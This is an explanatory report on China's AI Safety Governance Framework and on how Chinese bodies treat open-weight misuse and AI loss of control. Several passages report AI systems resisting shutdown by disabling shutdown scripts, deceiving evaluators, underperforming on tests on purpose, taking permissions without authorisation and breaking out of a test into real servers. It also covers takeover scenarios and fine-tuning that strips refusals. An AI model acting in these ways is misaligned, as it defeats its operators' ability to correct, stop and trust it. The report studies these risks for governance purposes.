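# China's concern over AI loss of control and the abuse of open-weight models, and its use of technical standards to govern them

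## What are the two dangers, and who writes China's AI rules?

China governs artificial intelligence (AI) through a mixture of laws, ministry rules and technical standards. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), control of politically sensitive content has driven most of the binding rules so far. Since 2024, however, the country's main cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework, with growing attention to two other dangers, that people lose control of an AI system and that criminals abuse powerful models anyone can download. The framework is not binding, but TC260 also drafts many of the standards that Chinese developers follow.

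### Weights, agents and the two dangers

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model gives useful answers, and they then determine what the model does with any input. A company that keeps the file on its own servers can sell access, watch for abuse and cut off a customer. If it publishes the file, it gives up all of that, because anyone with enough computing power can run the model privately and alter it.

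A model published in this way is open-weight. A fully open-source release would add the training code, and either the training data or a description good enough to let others rebuild the model. Few of the strongest models are released this fully. Chinese documents usually use "open-source model" for both kinds, so a Chinese warning about open-source AI is normally about downloadable weights. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are familiar examples of open-weight models, and the newsletter chinapolicy describes them as filling the gap left by China's ban on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers can also choose options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, with more openness for a model whose developer has shown it to be safe.

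Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a much smaller set of examples. A bank might use it to teach a general model about its products, for far less than the original training cost. According to chinapolicy's summary of his argument, Gao Wen of the Chinese Academy of Engineering attributed DeepSeek's popularity to this freedom to adapt a model without paying to train one. But models are also trained to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can remove those refusals.

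An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with software tools. It can open files, run programs and send messages, while a plain chatbot only answers questions. In its preface, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes new risks that cross borders and reach into the physical world, and links them to AI's move from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

Suppose a criminal downloads a model trained to refuse help with hacking, fine-tunes it until it stops refusing, and has it write malicious software. This is misuse, in which a model does harm that its user wants. Now suppose a company sets an agent to work overnight, and when an employee orders it to stop, the agent disables the shutdown program and carries on with the job. Nobody intended this. It is a small instance of loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot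 reliably correct or stop it. TC260 describes something similar in version 3.0, citing industry reports of unnamed models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts after a user told them to stop.

The two dangers also need different remedies. A developer can try to limit which people obtain a dangerous capability, so that criminals can't use it, or keep the capability out of the model. The company needs a system that follows instructions, and an off switch that still works if the system disobeys.

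Writers disagree about how bad things must get before the phrase "loss of control" applies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a catastrophe in which an AI evades its creators, acquires resources, copies itself and amasses power. The safety lab Apollo Research proposes three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. An agent running overnight on a server that an engineer can still unplug belongs at the mild end of any such scale. Evidence of mild cases suggests where to look for catastrophic ones, but does not by itself establish that they are near.

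Both dangers arise in open-weight models. TC260 warns in version 3.0 that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open-source model's safeguards, and that no one can repair every copy at once. Similarly, if a developer discovered after release that a model tended to resist shutdown, the copies already on other people's machines would keep that tendency. The committee also sees risks in closed models, and complains that outsiders can hardly audit their safeguards.

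The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), CSET's English translation of a Chinese AI standard, uses "safety" for accidents or unforeseen problems and "security" for deliberate abuse or sabotage. Chinese drafters don't have to choose between the two, so a single *anquan* document can cover both AI agents that escape human control and criminals who misuse AI.

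### The bodies that write the rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead author and enforcer of the country's binding AI regulations, according to Sheehan's guide to the Chinese bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* These regulations cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. CAC also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, which gives it close access to the top leadership. For most of the past five years, its interest in AI models was political and focused on what they might spread online. In roughly the last two years, it has also taken up AI-assisted cyberattacks, psychological harm and the practical risks of agents.

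TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), and its full name is National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of SAC. SAC issues all kinds of national standards together with the market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). On AI, though, TC260 follows CAC. According to the release notice in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), CAC guided the work on version 3.0, and Sheehan and Singer list TC260 as an organisation under CAC. Companies also take part in drafting. The drafters of TC260's 2025 standard for generative AI services, which CSET translated, include Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, universities and a research institute of the police ministry.

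The national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, also works under CAC. It coordinates cybersecurity work and the response to network incidents. Its role in AI is mostly technical. It released Governance Framework 2.0 jointly with TC260 and helped draft the same 2025 standard.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) leads on industrial uses of AI, broadly defined. It co-signs CAC's AI regulations, and its institutes and standards bodies carry out testing, evaluation and certification.

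The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, had little to do with AI policy before ChatGPT appeared. The leadership then gave it the job of coordinating the ministries, Sheehan reports, but never made the arrangement public, and outsiders cannot tell how well it works. The NDRC also leads the government's "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. Lately the promises of an AI law have come from its officials. A spokesman promised on 31 July 2026 to speed up the legislation, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November another official, Wang Ruomeng, repeated that promise and also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026).

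The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) handles export controls. Its *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint notice with the science ministry, proposes adding 23 AI technologies to the list of controlled exports. The proposal comes amid rivalry with Washington, but the ministry also cited preventing misuse as a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

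These remits overlap. MIIT, CAC's party office, the NDRC and SAC jointly issued a June 2024 guideline on standards for the AI industry, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Sheehan expects a new TC260 working group on AI safety to play a key role in how the party-state understands and handles the risks of the most advanced models, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concludes that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". Both can be right, since a committee may write the method for testing a model without having the power to stop its release. Sheehan also warns that turf wars are very hard to see from outside, so every account of who decides is partly informed guesswork.

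### What binds on paper

China still had no single national AI law in early November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Regulators have instead issued narrow rules for particular technologies and uses, based on existing cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this method "small-incision" legislation. The relevant instruments range from statutes down to committee guidance.

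| Rank | Who issues it | Binding on paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Yes |
| Departmental measure | CAC or a ministry, often several together | Yes |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | National standardization authorities | Yes |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | SAMR and SAC | No |
| Industry standard | The ministry or regulator of a sector | No |
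| Group standard | An industry association or similar body | No |
| Committee technical document | A standards committee such as TC260 | No |

The Cybersecurity Law is the statute that most often applies. Zhang and colleagues note that an October 2025 update added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. The best-known departmental measure is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services of August 2023, which is binding despite its modest title. A company whose public AI service could shape opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with CAC before launch, a procedure called filing. By chinapolicy's count, companies had filed 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025.

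A standard is narrower and more technical than either. The 2025 standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, requires at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks. Whether a company has to meet that figure depends on whether the standard is mandatory or recommended under the Standardization Law. The Standing Committee passed the current text in November 2017, and it took effect on 1 January 2018, according to NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*. Under Article 2, in Lexis China's translation, *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), mandatory standards "must be put in place", while the state "encourages the adoption" of recommended ones. According to China Justice Observer's summary of the law, no one may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. The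 "T" in GB/T marks a national standard as recommended, so on paper a company does not have to follow GB/T 45654-2025 or meet its 90 per cent threshold.

Industry standards are all recommended under the same article, although observers do not always describe them that way. In January 2024 the central bank issued three standards on open-source software in finance. Chinapolicy counts them among China's "mandatory sectoral rules". If they are industry standards in the legal sense, any obligation to follow them must come from another source, such as the central bank's authority over financial firms.

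Article 2 puts group standards in neither class. Because only mandatory standards carry a general duty to comply, a group standard does not bind a company that has not agreed to it. It can still be a first step toward an industry or national standard. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, speaking in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), described how an industry body can bring users and security firms together to write group standards, and perhaps the other two kinds later.

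Committee technical documents rank last in legal force. TC260's secretariat publishes a series of practice guides, which the preface to *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026) describes as "standards-related technical documents" that offer guidance. The Governance Framework has no more legal force than these. Even so, a document at this level can become the basis for a national standard. GB/T 45654-2025 grew out of a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024, and SAMR and SAC issued the standard fourteen months later. According to its introduction, the standard supports the filing procedure, which gives companies a practical reason to meet it even though the law only recommends it.

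Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that CAC deliberately did not rush to write more hard law after its rules on generative AI, and instead maintained its influence through TC260. This explanation fits 2026 less well because, according to Legal 500, China introduced or implemented rules that year on agents, AI companions, synthetic media and content labelling.

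### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- August 2023: CAC's Interim Measures make filing compulsory for certain public generative AI services.
- September 2024: TC260 introduces Governance Framework 1.0, as China Daily (2024) reported.
- January 2025: TC260 drafts a plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework, Sheehan and Singer note.
- 15 September 2025: Version 2.0 appears, a date given by Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*.
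- October 2025: An update to the Cybersecurity Law adds language on AI risk, according to Zhang and colleagues.
- 14 September 2026: TC260 releases version 3.0 at the opening of national cybersecurity week, Xinhua reports.
- 16 October 2026: MOFCOM proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies and opens a month of public comment.
- 3 November 2026: The NDRC promises faster AI legislation and life-cycle safety standards, ifeng reports.

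## What is the AI Safety Governance Framework, and for whom was it written?

The AI Safety Governance Framework lists the risks of AI and gives advice on addressing each one. It creates no duties or penalties. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also voluntary, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, called version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products, and thought companies could win users' trust by adopting its advice.

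### How the document works

In all three versions, TC260 first classifies the risks and then proposes technical countermeasures. It next sets out governance measures, which are the non-engineering steps that governments, companies and industry bodies should take, and ends with safety guidelines for the people who build, run and use AI.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) ends with a table that lists remedies for each risk, so an engineer can quickly find the advice on a particular one. For explainability, the difficulty of working out why a model gave a particular answer, the table lists two remedies. The first is clause 4.1.1(a), under which developers should keep improving their explanations of a system's structure and reasoning, and the second is a governance measure, more research on the subject. The advice is thin, because clause 4.1.1(a) contains no test or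 figure for judging when an explanation is good enough. A technical standard would have to supply one.

The current version has three classes of risk:

- Inherent risks come from the technology itself, including its models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. A model that confidently states falsehoods is an example.
- Application risks arise when people put AI to use, whether they use it carelessly or with criminal intent. AI-assisted cyberattacks belong here.
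- Derivative risks are the wider effects on society and the environment, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies. TC260 also puts AI's possible escape from human control in this class.

The classes overlap in practice. If a surgical robot injures a patient because its model produced a false output, the cause is an inherent flaw, but TC260 lists the injury as an application risk.

Version 1.0 had only the inherent and application classes. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* correctly describes the derivative class as an addition of 2025, while Geopolitechs mistakenly attributes all three classes to version 1.0. (SESEC is a European project that follows standardization in China.) Some of the risks in the new class had already appeared in 2024, when TC260 listed disruption of the traditional social order, and AI that might become uncontrollable, under ethical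 risks. Sheehan and Singer point out that version 1.0 had only a vague sentence on changing attitudes to employment, whereas version 2.0 predicted a significant fall in demand for traditional labour.

### Who drafted each version, and what changed

CAC backed all three versions, but different bodies organised the work. Geopolitechs reports that TC260 led the drafting of version 1.0 and gathered opinions from across the Chinese AI community, while CAC coordinated the release. According to CAC's announcement of version 2.0, which Geopolitechs translated, CNCERT organised the drafting under CAC's guidance and the result became a TC260 technical document. Sheehan and Singer report that the document's acknowledgements name government-linked technical institutes, laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei.

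TC260 itself organised the work on version 3.0. Xinhua names two participants, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre. The notice does not mention CNCERT, but it gives only examples, so CNCERT may still have taken part.

| Version | Date | Who organised the drafting | New risk categories | New appendices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | TC260 | Inherent and application risks | None |
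| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | CNCERT, for TC260 | Derivative risks | Risk-grading principles; principles for trustworthy AI |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | TC260 | Separate headings for agents and embodied AI | Risk management framework for agents |

Sheehan and Singer take the breadth of the group behind version 2.0 as a sign that the document could serve as a foundation for policy as well as a technical reference. That breadth also makes the text harder to interpret, because an outsider can see which risks the regulators, professors and companies agreed to list, but not how much any of them worries about a particular one.

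The newsletter Geopolitechs describes the step from 1.0 to 2.0 as a move from a "declaration" to an "operational manual", with more than 30 measures spread over the life of an AI system. This somewhat overstates the contrast. One of its examples of the added detail is version rollback, which means returning to an earlier release of a model when a new one misbehaves, but TC260 had already written in 2024 that commercial versions should be able to revert to previous ones.

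Version 1.0 arranged its advice by audience, addressing developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public in turn, while version 2.0 follows an AI system from development through deployment and operation to everyday use. SESEC expects the new arrangement to leave fewer gaps because it matches the way companies develop and apply AI products. Version 2.0 also introduced a scheme for grading risks by severity, which TC260 wanted the regulators of individual industries to adapt.

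Version 3.0 keeps the three classes and gives agents their own heading under application risks. TC260 divides agents' problems into identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool use, and memory. A list written for chatbots would not have been enough. For example, an agent may store notes from one task and rely on them in the next, so an attacker who plants a false note can cause a bad decision a week after the conversation has ended. The longest of the three appendices is also about agents.

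A separate heading covers embodied AI, meaning robots, vehicles and other machines through which AI acts on the physical world. A sudden change of light can distort what a robot perceives, and a faulty control program can make it hurt someone. TC260 is also concerned that in an automated warehouse or a convoy of connected vehicles, one machine's failure can spread to the others and stop the whole system. China Daily quotes Wen calling these additions "a structural shift in AI governance", because what an agent does in virtual space now has effects outside it.

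### How version 2.0 handles knowledge of weapons

The AI Safety Governance Framework's passages on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons show how it links a risk to a remedy. Version 2.0 lists "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to these weapons and to missiles as a real-world threat.

Developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may contain basic knowledge relevant to such weapons, according to China Daily's summary of the drafters' explanation. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and military applications. The chemistry behind some pesticides, for example, is close to that of nerve agents. Sheehan and Singer consider the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge.

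The drafters warn that extremists and terrorists may obtain the knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to the model to use in its answer. A person without training in chemistry could use such a system to find, explain and organize scattered technical papers.

One proposed countermeasure is to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training set. A model that wasn't trained on a synthesis route can't simply recall it. But this only partly addresses the risk, because retrieval can supply documents from outside the model after training. Filtering the training data doesn't block those documents, although it may leave the model less able to interpret them. If dual-use knowledge is unavoidable, developers can remove the most explicit material, but they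 can't remove all the chemistry a weapon-maker might need without making the model much less useful to chemists and doctors.

TC260 had already asked for the exclusion in 2024, in almost the same words, as a remedy for improper training data and data leaks. For weapons misuse itself, the 2024 table instead prescribed limiting what an AI service can be used for and tracing its end use. Neither measure helps much once a developer has published a model's weights. Filtering the training data still affects every copy of the model, unless someone trains the missing knowledge back in. In 2025, version 2.0 mainly added a fuller account of how the knowledge gets into a model and out again.

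"Loss of control" in this passage means that dangerous knowledge spreads beyond the governments and institutions that have kept it restricted. The danger is misuse rather than an AI escaping oversight, because the model does just what its user asks. Other parts of Version 2.0, chiefly its appendix on trustworthy AI, deal with AI that slips out of human control.

The phrase has additional meanings in the other versions. In 2024, TC260 used it for breakdowns of AI systems in finance, energy or transport after improper use or an outside attack. In version 3.0, the Chinese word for it, *shikong*, also describes a single robot that goes wrong and disrupts its group. Counting how often the term appears therefore overstates how much the framework discusses AI escaping human control.

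Concern about weapons knowledge also varies across the Chinese government. Its arms control white paper flagged the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, but left out other ways AI could help people misuse weapons of mass destruction or mount cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI.

### A document for foreigners or for Chinese developers?

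Sheehan and Singer ask whether the framework was written mainly for readers abroad or in China. They argue that a framework mainly for foreigners would be part of China's AI diplomacy, while one for Chinese ministries and developers would be much more likely to reflect what Chinese experts think and to indicate which rules are coming.

A fair amount of evidence suggests that the framework has a diplomatic purpose. TC260 wrote version 1.0 to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi Jinping had put forward that initiative in October 2023 (Mark 2024, *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*). Each version has an official English text. In version 1.0, TC260 supports a new AI institution within the United Nations framework and proposes studying an alliance on AI safety governance that would give developing countries a stronger voice. The list of risks also includes a complaint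 about "certain countries" that use export restrictions to disrupt the global AI supply chain, evidently a reference to American controls on advanced chips. SESEC judged version 1.0 neutral and adaptable enough for international adoption.

A CNCERT official also presented version 2.0 as a way to build cross-border governance and share the benefits of AI worldwide, and Lin, writing in China's official Science and Technology Daily, put "global collaboration" in the headline. In version 3.0, TC260 wants countries to coordinate their technical standards and gives a leading role to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said in a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, which CNR republished, that the framework offers a practical reference for the whole world, and stressed China's help for developing countries.

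But much of the framework would be of little interest to a diplomat. In 2024, TC260 advised government departments and operators of critical infrastructure to use strong passwords and multi-factor authentication, and asked ordinary users to keep children from becoming addicted to AI products. It also proposed registering AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity, a measure only a national regulator could carry out. According to AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* applies mainly to the private sector.

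The timing of the releases also suggests that the framework was written for a domestic audience. TC260 publishes each version during China's cybersecurity week. Sheehan and Singer observe that in 2025 Beijing could have saved version 2.0 for the United Nations General Assembly a week later, but instead used that occasion to launch a programme on international cooperation in spreading AI through the economy. Similarly, *AI Safety in China #17* reported that in 2024, two weeks after the release of version 1.0, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced a project at the United Nations to build AI capacity in other countries.

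Sheehan and Singer emphasise what TC260 did next. Four months after version 1.0, it had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework, and by October 2025 some of these, on labelling AI-made content, were in force. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. Within about a week it had also issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. National standards aren't needed to impress a foreign audience, so this work suggests that the framework was also meant for use within China.

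Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 serves mainly domestic purposes. They see it as a roadmap for the Chinese bureaucracy on standards and other regulatory tools, and as a way for China to lead by example abroad, but not as preparation for any particular international agreement. Geopolitechs similarly expected CAC to stick to regulation at home while the new world organisation represented China and its allies abroad.

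Their case is good but has weak points. The timing is weaker evidence of the intended audience than it seems, because TC260 has released all three versions during cybersecurity week, which falls in September every year.

The record of later standards is also uneven. Labelling rules help people recognise synthetic text and video, and CAC had wanted them well before TC260 wrote the framework's passages on extreme risks. Their quick adoption shows that the framework can lead to standards, but not that those passages will. In her talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI noted that a draft standard of May 2024 did not specify long-term risks, although the same committee discussed them at length in version 1.0 of the framework that September. Ng thought it remained to be seen how such concerns would enter the final standards.

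The diplomatic setting has also changed since Sheehan and Singer wrote in October 2025. Ten days after version 3.0 was released, Xi met Donald Trump at the White House and urged safeguards on AI, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, quotes Xi as saying there that AI "must be kept under human control", and the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents. The final principle of version 3.0 uses nearly the same words. Whichever audience TC260 had in mind, Chinese diplomats can now point to a detailed domestic text when they discuss AI safety with Washington. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, argues that Beijing wants an equal say in setting AI standards, and a published framework of its own would help with that.

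On balance, the framework as a whole still seems to have been written for a domestic audience. This is less certain for the few pages on catastrophe, which foreign analysts read most closely and which had led to the fewest standards when Sheehan and Singer made their argument.

### Do the drafters mean it, and why does political content still come first?

The framework's intended audience does not settle whether it is sincere. Lim reports that on 14 September 2026, the day TC260 released version 3.0 with its warnings about uncontrolled AI, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun sharply rebuked Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic. Amodei had written about the grave risks of AI and described its development as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. The rebuke was not necessarily hypocritical. In Lee's account, the ministry was dismissing the American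 proposal to slow development down as "fearmongering", and TC260 had not proposed a slowdown either. The first principle in every version of the framework is to encourage innovation, and version 3.0 adds regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new products under supervision with some room for mistakes.

The better reason for doubt is that Chinese institutions do not rank these dangers very high. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that people could lose control of very advanced AI, but rates this a medium-to-low governance priority because it is unlikely in the near term. Describing the period before Anthropic's powerful Mythos model appeared, one speaker in ChinaTalk's May 2026 interview *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that officials "haven't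 made up their mind" about it. Sheehan and Singer find that China still puts development ahead of risk in both words and practice, and say only that the technical detail in version 2.0 may be giving some substance to what had been mostly symbolic talk.

The party settled its position on political content long ago. Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, but Sheehan and Singer do not expect the newer ones to displace political content as the first concern of China's binding rules. Privacy, discrimination and jobs have been secondary concerns. CAC regulated online speech before it regulated AI, so it already had the staff, powers and experience dealing with companies when chatbots arrived. Political content is also a more immediate problem, because a chatbot can give the public a politically awkward answer on the day it launches, whereas AI-assisted weapons are still a predicted risk.

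The filing rule puts influence over the public ahead of dangerous capabilities. It applies to services that can shape opinion or mobilise people, regardless of how much the model knows about chemistry or how well it can hack. If two models were equally useful to a terrorist but only one was behind a popular chatbot, the rule would cover only that one. In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 listed threats to "ideological security" and AI-made propaganda alongside cyberattacks and weapons, so a company that follows the framework faithfully will also filter political content.

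## What do Chinese officials mean when they warn of AI loss of control?

Chinese officials mostly use "loss of control" to mean an agent doing something nobody authorised, and more rarely to mean AI permanently escaping human control. In the same documents they also warn, usually in other terms, that AI weakens the Communist Party's hold over information and technology. Since 2024, TC260 has moved from a single sentence about a distant takeover to a much greater focus on agents that companies already run.

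### How the warning changed between 2024 and 2026

Version 1.0 lists the takeover last among its risks. In the official English text, TC260 wrote that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, "attempting to seize control from humans". The Chinese text is more cautious. In a translation by the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, the scenario is only "not ruled out". The group called it a "final flourish" on a list of more practical risks.

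That was fair, judging by the remedies. Version 1.0 lists only two technical measures for the whole group of ethical risks that includes the takeover. One deals with discrimination, and the other provides for emergency controls on AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and services that affect public health and safety. Neither would help against an AI that copied itself out of a research laboratory.

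A year later, TC260 repeated the four steps almost word for word in version 2.0 of the framework and added a possible cause, sudden and unexpected "leaps" in AI's intelligence (quoted in Jiang 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). The committee also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. A new appendix supports this principle by requiring ultimate human control, meaning that a person makes the final decision, and value alignment, meaning that AI is trained to pursue goals people accept. The phrases "circuit breakers" and "one-click control", in use since version 2.0, describe ways for people to halt a system in an emergency.

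Jiang reports that Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said the new principle should guard against runaway risks to human survival and development and keep AI firmly under human control. Jiang also cites Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who called the principle a "major leap" in the logic of governance. In Wang's view, the main aim has shifted from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control.

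Wang's commentary appeared on CAC's website, so the regulator was evidently content with this reading of the principle. The commentary is weaker evidence of how much officials worry about loss of control, since Wang was explaining a wider set of changes and listed humanity's long-term survival alongside national security and social stability as things the framework protects.

Version 3.0 includes loss of control in all three classes of risk. TC260 describes inherent risks in which models break rules to finish a task, take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. The application risks include an agent that starts with a legitimate job and then attacks a computer system on its own initiative. TC260 still classes AI escaping human control altogether as a derivative risk. Unlike the 2024 scenario, the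 behaviours described under inherent and application risks do not require AI to be self-aware.

TC260 now cites incidents as well. Besides the models that interfered with their own shutdown, it mentions models that recognised a test and deliberately did worse in it, or concealed what they had done. Others broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. The committee names no model or company, but the last case closely resembles an incident of July 2026. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on the website of the Party journal Qiushi, describes how two OpenAI models left a security test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The researchers had lowered the models' safeguards for the test but forbidden direct access to the internet.

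Other cases followed. Cao Yuanlong (2026), in *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱*, a report for Guangming Daily, lists similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, and a study by Britain's AI Security Institute in which models exceeded their authority in 10 of 122 test runs. In the Qingzhou broadcasting centre's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said the effect on diplomacy is that risks experts used to explore through imagined scenarios now have real cases to investigate. Version 3.0, which came out less than two months after the Hugging Face incident, was probably also drafted with real cases in mind.

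State media have not treated these cases as proof of the older fear. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *AI越界警示* (2026) uses a narrower term, "behavioural overstepping", for a model that exceeds its task or authority and carries out operations nobody allowed. The newspaper reports that a Chinese institute reproduced such behaviour in some leading models, but it does not accept that AI in general is out of control, let alone conscious. It also points out that some tests switched off protections that ordinary users' products have, and that finding a public answer sheet does less harm than breaking into a working system. These cautions are reasonable, but they bear more on how often an ordinary user might encounter the problem than on whether it exists.

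The preface to version 3.0 raises a longer-term concern about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps build a better AI, which is then better at building the next one. TC260 sees signs that this has begun, and calls for vigilance in case the speed and direction of AI development exceed what people can foresee and control. Even if every system in the chain followed its orders, the people in charge could lose track of what the newest one can do.

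Chinese companies still want self-improving AI. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this area. Zhipu (Z.AI) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The preface only recommends watching the trend, and does not propose that developers stop or ask permission before letting an AI train its successor.

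### The essay in Qiushi

On 16 November 2026, two months after version 3.0, the warning appeared in the print edition of Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, in Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the difficulties of governing AI internationally. Qing wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even endanger human survival.

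jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival, to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Hong had written about threats to human survival a year earlier, and TC260 promises in version 3.0 of its guidance to act promptly against risks to "human survival and development". But Hong's text was a professor's commentary and TC260 is a technical committee, whereas Party officials read Qiushi to learn what the leadership thinks.

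It is harder to tell how much of the essay is policy. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and that it does not call for slowing down. Qing's main safety recommendation is to build systems of law, monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. Almost the same sentence appears in Zhong's July commentary and in the final principle of version 3.0, so it is clearly an official formula. The formula does not include the essay's line about models escaping human constraints, so that warning may be Qing's own.

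Qing's essay also devotes little space to the danger. It comes up at the end of a paragraph, after deepfakes, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Much of the rest of the essay is about the gap between rich and poor countries and the harm done by export controls. Qing recommends that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. Governments that followed this advice would postpone work on the most alarming danger in the essay.

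Still, the editors did not regard the line on human survival as a slip. On 27 November they published a shorter piece on Qiushi's website, drawn from the essay's account of the dangers, in which they kept the line and referred readers to the full text.

The Chinese phrase *zhineng baofa* can mean an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, but jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take it more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. On that reading, Qing was only describing very fast progress. TC260 had used the term more precisely in September, to mean recursive improvement, in the preface to version 3.0.

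Not all Party journals take this view. Yang Jianlei's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), published that June in the journal Red Flag Manuscripts, treats panic about machines replacing people as a misunderstanding of the technology. Yang describes AI as a new tool of production with no independent consciousness or moral responsibility. This does not quite contradict Qing, since a tool without consciousness can still do something its owner never wanted. But Yang's article gives little reason to think that AI might threaten human survival.

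### Three meanings of control

Apollo Research grades loss of control by severity. The Chinese texts also differ over who has lost control, and the passages below are grouped by whether it is the person running an agent, humanity as a whole, or the Party-state.

| Passage | What it describes | Who loses control |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, ethical risks | AI gathers resources, copies itself and competes with people for control | Humanity |
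| Version 1.0, online and cognitive risks | AI content threatens "ideological security"; bots shape public opinion | The Party-state |
| Version 2.0, derivative risks | The same contest for control, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Humanity |
| Version 3.0, model risks | Models take permissions, hide abilities or refuse instructions | The person running the model |
| Version 3.0, cybersecurity risks | An agent attacks a system in order to finish a legitimate task | The person running the agent, and the victim |
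| Version 3.0, preface | AI improves itself faster than people can foresee | Humanity |
| Qiushi essay | Models show signs of escape now and may threaten survival later | The person running the model now, humanity later |

The Qiushi sentence combines two of these meanings. Its evidence is "signs" in today's models, presumably incidents like the one in July, but its conclusion is about humanity's survival. The main disagreement in the Chinese debate is over whether such signs support that conclusion.

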